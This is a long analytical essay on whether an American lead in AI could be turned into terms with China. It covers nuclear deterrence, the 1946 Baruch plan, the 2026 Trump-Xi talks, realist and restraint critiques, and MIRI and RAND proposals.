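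Faster AI research matters mainly because it could produce a lead large enough for the other routes to work. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, a seven-month lead is worth about a fivefold advantage. If automated research raised that growth to 225-fold a year, the same lead would be worth a 24-fold advantage. The case for decisive power depends heavily on this route. This route works only if the leader keeps its new methods secret and stays in control of the AI that invents them.

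### The doubt that winning allows domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against even the likely winner's interests. For much of the paper they grant that AGI is feasible soon, that a state with sole control of it would gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate the world), that national security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They then question whether sole control of AGI would let a state dominate the world.

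Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI advancing through numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI defeats anyone who is one level behind. If progress is more continuous, a state might need level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up, especially when the follower can copy. Security at AI companies is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only the top level would stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. A desperate rival could resort to sabotage or missiles. And if earlier general-purpose technologies are a guide, military strength will still depend mainly on having many of the important weapons.

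Recursive self-improvement could still open a gap wide enough for the leader to dominate. One reply is that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI could not dominate other states. This reply is weaker than the others because it suggests racing is less likely to succeed, but gives no reason to doubt that a leader who kept control could dominate.

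They also deny that the winner would be free to use its AI as it pleased once the AI was aligned. Alignment deals with only one of the five catastrophes they consider, a takeover by AI with its own goals. The winner would still face misuse by whoever controlled the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions ending in collapse, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Dealing with these takes laws, treaties and public debate, which a race leaves little time for.

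They sum up the argument in payoffs for each state, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for a state | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the payoffs in the last column, racing still never does worse than holding back. It ties at 3 if the rival holds back, and gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their conclusion from that column, that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, therefore needs another premise. The one they supply is that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose China would hold back with a probability of 20% if the United States raced. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Holding back is worth more only if China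 would then hold back with a probability above about 47%.

They also suggest that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If the risk of extinction made a two-sided race worth −1, a state would do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race. They take no position on that case because they think no rival is certain to race whatever happens.

They doubt that the coalition could dominate China. If it can't, its demands have to be part of a deal that China would prefer to carrying on alone.

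### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

As long as China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the coalition can't threaten the Chinese government's survival without risking American cities. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, by outside estimates, carried by missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. To remove the risk, the coalition would have to destroy nearly all of them, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down those that were launched.

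Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so hunters rely mainly on sound. AI could pick a faint engine noise out of the background, but only if someone had placed a sensor close enough to record it. If a submarine patrols a million square kilometres and a sensor can detect it from 10 kilometres away, covering the area takes about 3,200 sensors. If the submarine is quieter and the range falls to 2 kilometres, it takes about 80,000. Better analysis would increase the range, and AI-run factories might make the sensors cheap. But China could cut cables, send out decoys or keep its submarines in defended waters near its coast. The coalition would also have to know where every submarine was when it attacked.

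Destroying the whole arsenal would be harder. If China had 300 separate launchers and the coalition could destroy each with a probability of 99%, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.96% per launcher. Missile defences could stop missiles from a few surviving launchers, but the coalition could lose cities if those defences didn't work the first time.

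Attacking the command system looks more efficient, because one failure could keep many launchers from firing. But the attacker would have to get into isolated networks and be sure that no order could get through by another route. A government that feared such an attack could let commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. British submarines already carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for that situation. Such arrangements protect deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

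Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could weaken deterrence by helping to locate weapons, attacking command centres with autonomous weapons, and speeding up decisions until there is no time to use a hotline. They add that merely believing a rival can do these things might be enough to weaken deterrence. A government that thought its missiles were vulnerable would take ambiguous warnings more seriously and keep its forces closer to launch.

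Amodei and his critics are all uncertain here, for good reasons. The AI in question does not exist, navies keep their data on detecting submarines secret, and each side would adapt to the other. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power seem the safer guide for now. But the coalition would have to be almost sure of success before it relied on a disarming attack, while China might feel threatened by a one-in-ten chance of one. Partly weakening China's deterrent could therefore frighten Beijing without giving Washington much it could use.

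### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has had a lead in a technology that looked decisive before. It was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. That four-year lead was twice as long as the two years at the top of the range Anthropic wants for AI.

The United States tried almost at once to use its nuclear monopoly to negotiate terms with other countries. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to production plants, and would send inspectors into every country. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge.

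Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it.

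The monopoly did not compel the Soviet Union to accept, for several reasons:

- The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and kept them in parts, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe.
- Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies were supplying American designs. Accepting the plan meant giving up a weapon he expected to have soon.
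- A threat to bomb a recent ally was hard to believe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should be ready to threaten war to get Soviet agreement, but the American government never did so.
- The plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans also tested two more at Bikini Atoll that July, weeks after Baruch's speech.

The Soviet Union was not even especially cautious during the American nuclear monopoly. It blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States supplied the city by airlift and sent bombers to Britain, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Americans also didn't know how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

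Supporters of the entente strategy can reply that AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that help the leader. AI can help design its successor, which a bomb could not, so a lead in AI might grow. The coalition could run millions of copies of a model, while the United States had only nine bombs. It could also apply pressure without killing anyone, by disrupting computer systems or withholding technology. Cures for major diseases would be a much better incentive than anything Baruch could offer.

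Other differences favour the follower. China is six to eight months behind, while the Soviet Union was four years behind. China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked, and it can learn a lot about American models by paying to use them. Everyone could also see what had happened to Hiroshima, while an AI lead might be invisible until someone used it. Of the supporters' points, the growing lead is the most important, because without it China could refuse and wait, as Stalin did.

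### What each side would promise

Amodei says only that adversaries would give up competing with the democracies. An agreement would have to be much more specific. China might agree to train its largest models only in data centres open to inspection, keep AI out of certain weapons, and stop copying American models. In return it might get advanced chips, access to the best models, new medicines, and a promise that the coalition would not try to overthrow its government. Baruch's experience suggests that the two sides would disagree as much about the order of these steps as about the steps themselves.

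The terms would also need inspectors, from both sides and from third countries, who could count chips and examine training records, though they would face the problems already described in telling one use of a chip from another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which reveals cheating, from enforcement, which penalizes it. They think enforcement would need to be very strong and respond even to small violations, and they know of few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

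The coalition's own promise is harder to make credible, because the coalition could break it once its lead is decisive (the commitment problem). The coalition could try to reassure China in three ways.

The coalition and China could stage the benefits, exchanging small concessions every year instead of making one large trade. Suppose each side receives something worth 10 a year and gives up 6 to provide its own part. A side that cheats saves 6 once but loses a net gain of 4 in every later year, so it does better by keeping the deal if the chance that the deal continues for another year is at least 60%. But as the coalition's lead grows, China's contribution becomes less valuable to it. If that contribution falls from 10 to 7, the coalition gains only 1 a year and does better by keeping the deal only if the chance of continuing is at least 86%. Staging therefore works worst if the lead keeps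 widening, as supporters hope it will.

*Shared control.* The coalition could give China part of the encrypted weights, as MacAskill proposes doing for allies, so that nobody could run the most powerful systems without Chinese consent. This would be a convincing assurance, but China would use its veto to protect its own interests, and many members would see the arrangement as giving away their victory.

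*Limits on the leader.* The coalition could accept inspections and training limits too. It could also promise not to build systems aimed at China's submarines and nuclear command. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences partly so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. If China could still retaliate, it would have much less to fear from a broken promise. But a country can leave such an agreement, as the United States did in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

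Each of these measures works by leaving China some power to punish the coalition, so the coalition can make its offer more believable only by accepting a less decisive lead. China might find such terms attractive, but they would resemble an agreement between rivals of similar strength more than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States already leads in AI and is talking to Beijing about it, which partly tests whether a lead can be turned into terms. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Fudan University credited the May meeting with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new consultation channels would achieve.

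The September talks were more specific. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in New York just before the summit, and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

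In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But just before the Shenzhen meeting, the alert mechanism was still not operating, and VOA reported that officials were relying mostly on direct contact between senior people.

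The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding about the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

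There is little sign that the American lead led to any of this. The United States proposed the alert system, and both countries benefit from it. Human control was not a new concession by China either, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has not accepted inspections, limits on its AI training or any change in how it governs. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group judges in Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* that the United States has "gained nothing" strategically, while China has benefited from the easing of the technology embargo and from the American position on Taiwan.

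Offering China benefits has not worked well either. Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind in making its own. In the week of the summit, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. That would be a staged benefit, but he apparently asked for nothing in return.

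China's control of rare earths has had a clearer effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts how the United States extended its export restrictions in September 2025 to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures. The United States needed rare earths immediately, so China's threat to stop supplying them changed American policy within weeks.

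Supporters can fairly object that this tests a different strategy. A lead of six to eight months is not decisive, and Trump has not offered China anything like Amodei's bargain. The lead may also have helped persuade Beijing to talk, though nobody can check this without knowing what China would have done otherwise. Still, even an early form of the bargain would require the United States to link chips to AI safety, and so far it has discussed them separately. New US limits on renting chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, two days after China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

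The talks also show how hard it is to rely on an American promise. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promised, and that Chinese officials can see the infighting in his administration and don't know whom to talk to. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. The coalition's bargain would have to last far longer than the truce, through many changes of government in every member state.

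## Realist and restraint critiques of American primacy in AI

Many critics doubt that the United States should even want the kind of superiority in AI that would let it set terms. They object to primacy, the policy of keeping the United States stronger than any rival. Their arguments come from three schools of thought:

- *Realists* study how states seek security when no higher authority protects them. They expect states to resist any country that threatens to dominate them, whatever its form of government.
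- *Advocates of grand-strategic restraint* want fewer American commitments abroad, because they think primacy costs more than it protects.
- *Advocates of AI restraint* want to slow or limit powerful AI itself, and think no state should win a race to build it.

Some people belong to more than one of these schools, and some realists reject both kinds of restraint where China is concerned.

### Balancing against a democratic hegemon

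Realists would expect an AI lead held by democracies to worry almost any state outside the coalition, whereas Amodei's plan assumes it will mostly worry autocracies. A government can't know what a stronger state will want in ten years, so it has to consider what that state could do, and a drone army is just as dangerous to foreigners when a democracy controls it.

Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours restraint, says states can respond to an overwhelmingly powerful rival by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). It reports that restrainers see the pursuit of global hegemony as self-defeating, because it overextends the country that attempts it and provokes others to balance. This argument is about power in general, but AI offers examples. China's attempt to make its own advanced chips is internal balancing,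 and WAICO, its new AI organisation, could become a weak form of external balancing.

A coalition could provoke this response even if it wanted its lead only for defence. Realists call this problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm.

Robert Wright uses international law to reach a similar conclusion in Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad*. He accepts for the sake of argument that a Chinese lead would be worrying, and asks why an American one would not be. He lists American attacks that he says violated the UN Charter, including Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in January 2026. He writes that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He thinks people should judge a state by how it treats other countries as well as by how it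 governs its own.

Wright is too kind to China, whose forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a 1988 clash over a reef in the South China Sea. China was also too weak for most of this period to attempt much, so its record is poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead. But his list helps explain why Beijing would not find a coalition of democracies reassuring.

Other democracies probably find American primacy in AI somewhat reassuring. Democracies have rarely gone to war with each other, and many American allies have joined Pax Silica. France's support for Mistral looks more like insurance against an unreliable supplier than an attempt to balance American power.

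The best reply to the realists is that balancing may come too late. No alliance of great powers formed against the United States in the years after 1991. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American advantage was too large for anyone to balance, and that American primacy was therefore stable. China needed decades to build forces that could challenge the United States in the western Pacific, and rivals would not have that long if an AI lead became decisive within a few years.

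Alliances would also do little to help a country short of chips. By the earlier formula, partners that doubled China's computing power would shorten the American lead by only about three months, and few countries with that many advanced chips side with China.

Realists can answer that China has ways to balance against the United States other than AI. It can build more nuclear warheads, put pressure on Taiwan or restrict rare earth exports, and restricting them has already changed American policy once. A rival that expects it will soon be too late to respond also has a reason to act early, through sabotage or even preventive war.

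Realists disagree about how dangerous China is. John Mearsheimer expects any great power that can dominate its region to try, and has long argued for containing China. Stephen Walt, in *Hedging on Hegemony*, argues that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail and that Beijing would be unwise to attempt it. He wants the United States to help its Asian partners balance against China while working with Beijing on a more stable regional order. The host of The International Security Podcast introduced this view as defensive realism, which holds that the two countries are not destined for war.

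Mearsheimer's view would support denying chips to China but would not support the coalition's promotion of democracy. Walt's view would prioritize making countries such as Japan and India harder to coerce, and a modest American lead might be enough for that.

### What restraint would change

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply the grand strategy of restraint to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. In their view, a gap between the two countries matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. They expect several centres of AI power in the coming decades.

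On this view, the United States would change course in several ways:

- *Trade.* It would rely less on export controls and other coercive measures, and more on diplomacy to secure the chips and minerals it needs. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths, so it can retaliate.
- *Allies.* It would welcome a Europe that provides more of its own defence. It would also build looser partnerships with countries, investment funds and companies that can supply what AI needs.
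- *Armed forces.* It would replace some personnel with drones and spend less on defence.
- *Regulation.* It would regulate AI companies lightly at home so that they could grow.

Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead the world in AI. They differ from Amodei mainly in thinking that the country can tolerate a strong China.

Primacy in AI is cheaper for taxpayers than military primacy, because private investors fund most American AI. Its main drawbacks are probably lost trade, Chinese retaliation and new commitments abroad. The Gulf data centres, for example, would give the United States more assets to defend within range of Iranian missiles.

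The Quincy Institute (2025), another think tank that favours restraint, describes how the belief that scientific exchange threatens national security has overshadowed cooperation between the United States and China, and discusses a model of "smart openness". The paper concerns research in general, so it supports contact with Chinese scientists more than any particular view of AI primacy.

The case for restraint depends heavily on nuclear deterrence. If AI let a rival disable American missiles, falling behind in AI could endanger the homeland, and by Lonergan and Jensen's own test the United States would have to prevent that. Drones could also undermine restraint, because a president may find it easier to start a war that risks few American lives.

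### Whether China is racing

Some advocates of AI restraint think the AI race with China is largely an American invention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion leaves open whether China is competing hard in chips, robots and ordinary AI.

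*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The paper also cites signs that China takes AI very seriously, including a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both are consistent with a government that wants a strong AI industry, whether or not it believes in superintelligence.

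*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if the narrative of an AI race takes hold, China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. The paper also notes that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. If that is right, there may still be time to avoid a race.

Supporters reply that a weaker United States would not remove China's reasons to race. Chinese companies would still want customers, its army better weapons, and its officials economic growth. An American slowdown might reduce Beijing's fear of being dominated, but it would also improve China's chance of winning.

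In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China would keep going and win if American companies slowed down "complete BS". Nobody has tested his confidence or Amodei's, because American companies have never slowed down for long. But even if China were just as motivated to race after an American slowdown, it could still progress more slowly, since its developers learn so much from American models.

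That dependence also supports an argument in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the race has no finish line, because countries keep accumulating dangerous military capabilities, and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because AI knowledge leaks easily. AI products also have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its market. The point about leaks, like ChinaTalk's comparison with a cyclist, becomes weaker if the new defences against copying work.

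### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies have reason to want the public to believe in a race with China, because a government that fears losing is more likely to approve data centres, buy AI and avoid regulating it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, sent the newly inaugurated President Trump the message "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. In an earlier essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same framing in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told the government as it prepared its AI Action Plan.

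Lobbyists have used the argument to oppose AI regulation. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a reprint of the Lawfare article, quotes advertisements that supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and warned against letting China get the upper hand. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm. The committee argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority, and it raised more than $125 million in a year.

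Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* makes the harshest version of the charge, calling the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". One of its examples is the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who faces local opposition to a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah. He told CNN that anyone who wanted China to take over American democracy should stop building data centres.

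"Nothing more" goes too far. The Chinese government's record of repression and the measured progress of its AI companies are real, regardless of who benefits from mentioning them. Many officials also believe in the contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials. They spoke bluntly about trying to keep China from getting ahead, and they had little reason to pretend in private.

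The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip sales to China, and both cite American leadership, so at least one of them must be wrong about how to preserve it.

Whether a policy would protect the lead is a better test than its supporters' motives. Alexander estimated that moderate safety rules would shorten the lead by about three days, while large chip sales to China could shorten it by months. If someone cites competition with China to oppose the rules but supports the sales, it is hard to believe that the lead is their main concern. Amodei does better on this test because he opposes the sales and supports rules that would slow his own company. But the policies he supports would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the test can't show that he is disinterested.

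### Détente while China is behind

Ferguson, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, accepts that the United States is ahead and concludes that it should negotiate. In his June 2026 working paper, he describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and he wants both to end in agreements.

Ferguson's main worry is that American progress gives China a reason to act first. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model meant that for at least six months the United States could find software flaws that China could not. He thinks that Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack, and that China's most obvious response would be to take control of Taiwan's chip factories.

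Ferguson cites Eyck Freymann's suggestion that China, instead of invading or blockading Taiwan, could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight. The United States could threaten to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, but Ferguson doubts that China would believe the threat, because they give America most of its advantage in computing power.

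He also thinks the United States can't afford an open-ended arms race. The country has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and interest is projected to reach twice the defence budget by 2036. He sees its failure to reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force as a further sign of its limits. His view is close to the restrainers' argument about cost, although he reaches it from Cold War history.

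Ferguson proposes two agreements. In the first, the AI companies would commit to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. In the second, the United States and China would use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

They would have to move quickly, because once anyone can download a model like Mythos, an agreement could cover only its successors. Anthropic estimated that others, including open-source developers, would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, which means between October 2026 and October 2027 if counted from its announcement in April 2026.

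Supporters of the entente strategy can use part of this argument, because the American lead may make Beijing willing to negotiate. Ferguson says that China needs to discuss limits now because it is behind. But he also notes that the Soviet Union was not ready for arms control until it had caught up in strategic forces. Stalin rejected the American plan in 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind. Ferguson answers that China is vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, but the Soviet Union was also vulnerable to one.

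Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Unlike in Amodei's plan, the United States would have to give up the prospect of permanent superiority in exchange for Chinese limits. Supporters who defend the lead as a bargaining chip therefore have to be willing to make that trade.

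### An agreement to stop

The most detailed proposal for AI restraint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrolled AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. They say even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

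They agree with Amodei that the United States can't solve the problem by stopping alone, which they think would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. Their agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
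2. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
3. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at first, to check that people were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones.
4. Governments would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring.
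5. Violators would face diplomacy and sanctions, and then stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

The limit is low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two years to reach the limit if each performed a million billion useful calculations a second, which is realistic for low-precision training.

Scher and colleagues admit that the limits on research are controversial, but include them because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable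 and perhaps impossible.

The halt could last for decades. Governments would lift it once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and the world had strong controls on misuse. People could keep using existing AI, and countries could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead, could leak secrets through inspections and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the risk of abuse is worse on the present course, which could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also admit that neither Washington nor Beijing is yet willing to accept the plan, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

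Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take the opposite view. They point out that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. For the same reason, each would be tempted to cheat on an agreement. MIRI's plan leaves the chips in existence, so a country that left the agreement might need little time to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle the chips and their supply chain, which might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they chose the milder plan to keep today's AI in use.

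The rest of the world might object to a halt too. China and the United States would be the only initial members of the agreement's executive council, and Ferguson's plan also relies on their joint dominance. Kumari warns that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules if the two powers set them. A realist would expect some of those countries to resist, just as they might resist an American hegemon.

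### Alternatives from RAND

Several RAND researchers reject a sprint to AGI but do not call for a halt. Mazarr and Agachi argue that the United States has plans for AI technology but lacks a comprehensive national strategy for the changes AI will bring. They describe six archetypal strategies and identify "no-regret" first steps that suit all of them.

Protecting models from theft probably qualifies, since it helps whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty. Cutting safety tests to gain a few weeks would not, because those weeks might be worthless. Strict chip controls are harder to classify, because their value depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

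Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy's measures to protect American AI and counter an enemy's AI would still be useful if China got ahead, and they would not limit the pace of progress. The entente strategy has no comparable plan in case the coalition falls behind.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon decided by how widely people use AI. Others share this view. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power depends on deploying AI across the economy and earning public trust. It adds that China may already be years ahead in deployment because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

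The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* adds that China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots, and that withholding chips won't offset such advantages. It estimates that American models lead by only two to three months, well below the six to eight that the main measurements suggest. But a longer lead in models would do little to close a gap in their use.

The table compares these plans. An asterisk marks an inference from a plan's general aims.

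| Plan | Chips | Allies | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy | Keep them from China and share them with members | A coalition that agrees on terms | Stay clearly ahead, and slow down only as far as the lead allows |
| No-regret steps (Mazarr and Agachi) | Secure the supply, and avoid controls that pay off in only one future* | Build ties that are useful however AI develops* | Don't stake everything on one date for AGI* |
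| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Reduce reliance on a few vulnerable factories* | Plan joint defences against AI-enabled attacks* | Neither race nor restrict |
| Diffusion marathon (RAND) | Put more of them to work in the economy* | Help allies adopt AI, and learn from them* | Hurry adoption more than frontier research |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Track and inspect them everywhere | Work with China first, then nearly every country | Stop frontier training, perhaps for decades |

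Supporters of the entente strategy can accept much of the RAND advice, since a coalition could protect its data centres and spread the use of AI while pursuing a lead. The two approaches conflict when there isn't enough money, chips or political attention for both. If AI soon automates AI research, the frontier deserves priority, because a country could fall far behind while deploying older models in places like hospitals. If progress stays gradual, wide use is probably worth more than extending the lead by a few months.

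### Where the critics disagree

None of these critics thinks the United States should aim for an "eternal 1991", but they give incompatible advice. Lonergan and Jensen want light regulation so that American AI companies can grow, while MIRI wants to stop those companies from training better models. A realist who wants to contain China could support strict chip controls, which Lonergan and Jensen would relax. MIRI would also need them, but would eventually want China to help enforce them. Enforcement could involve Washington in disputes worldwide, the sort of commitment that restrainers want to avoid.

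RAND researchers have looked for principles that more than one school could accept. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives. They think this requires a global security arrangement stable enough to give people time to work out how to live with AI.

Beba Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, starts from the premise that national leaders owe special protection to their own citizens but must also prevent grave harm to anyone, of whatever nationality. She argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that pose catastrophic and irreversible risks, and could then pursue national advantage with those that remain, instead of simply trading one duty against the other.

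Her rule would exclude a race that carried a large risk of losing control of AI, even if winning would make Americans safer from China. Amodei could accept the rule and reply that a permanent dictatorship is also catastrophic and irreversible, so the rule may also exclude letting China win. If every available strategy carries one of these risks, leaders still have to weigh permanent dictatorship against loss of control.
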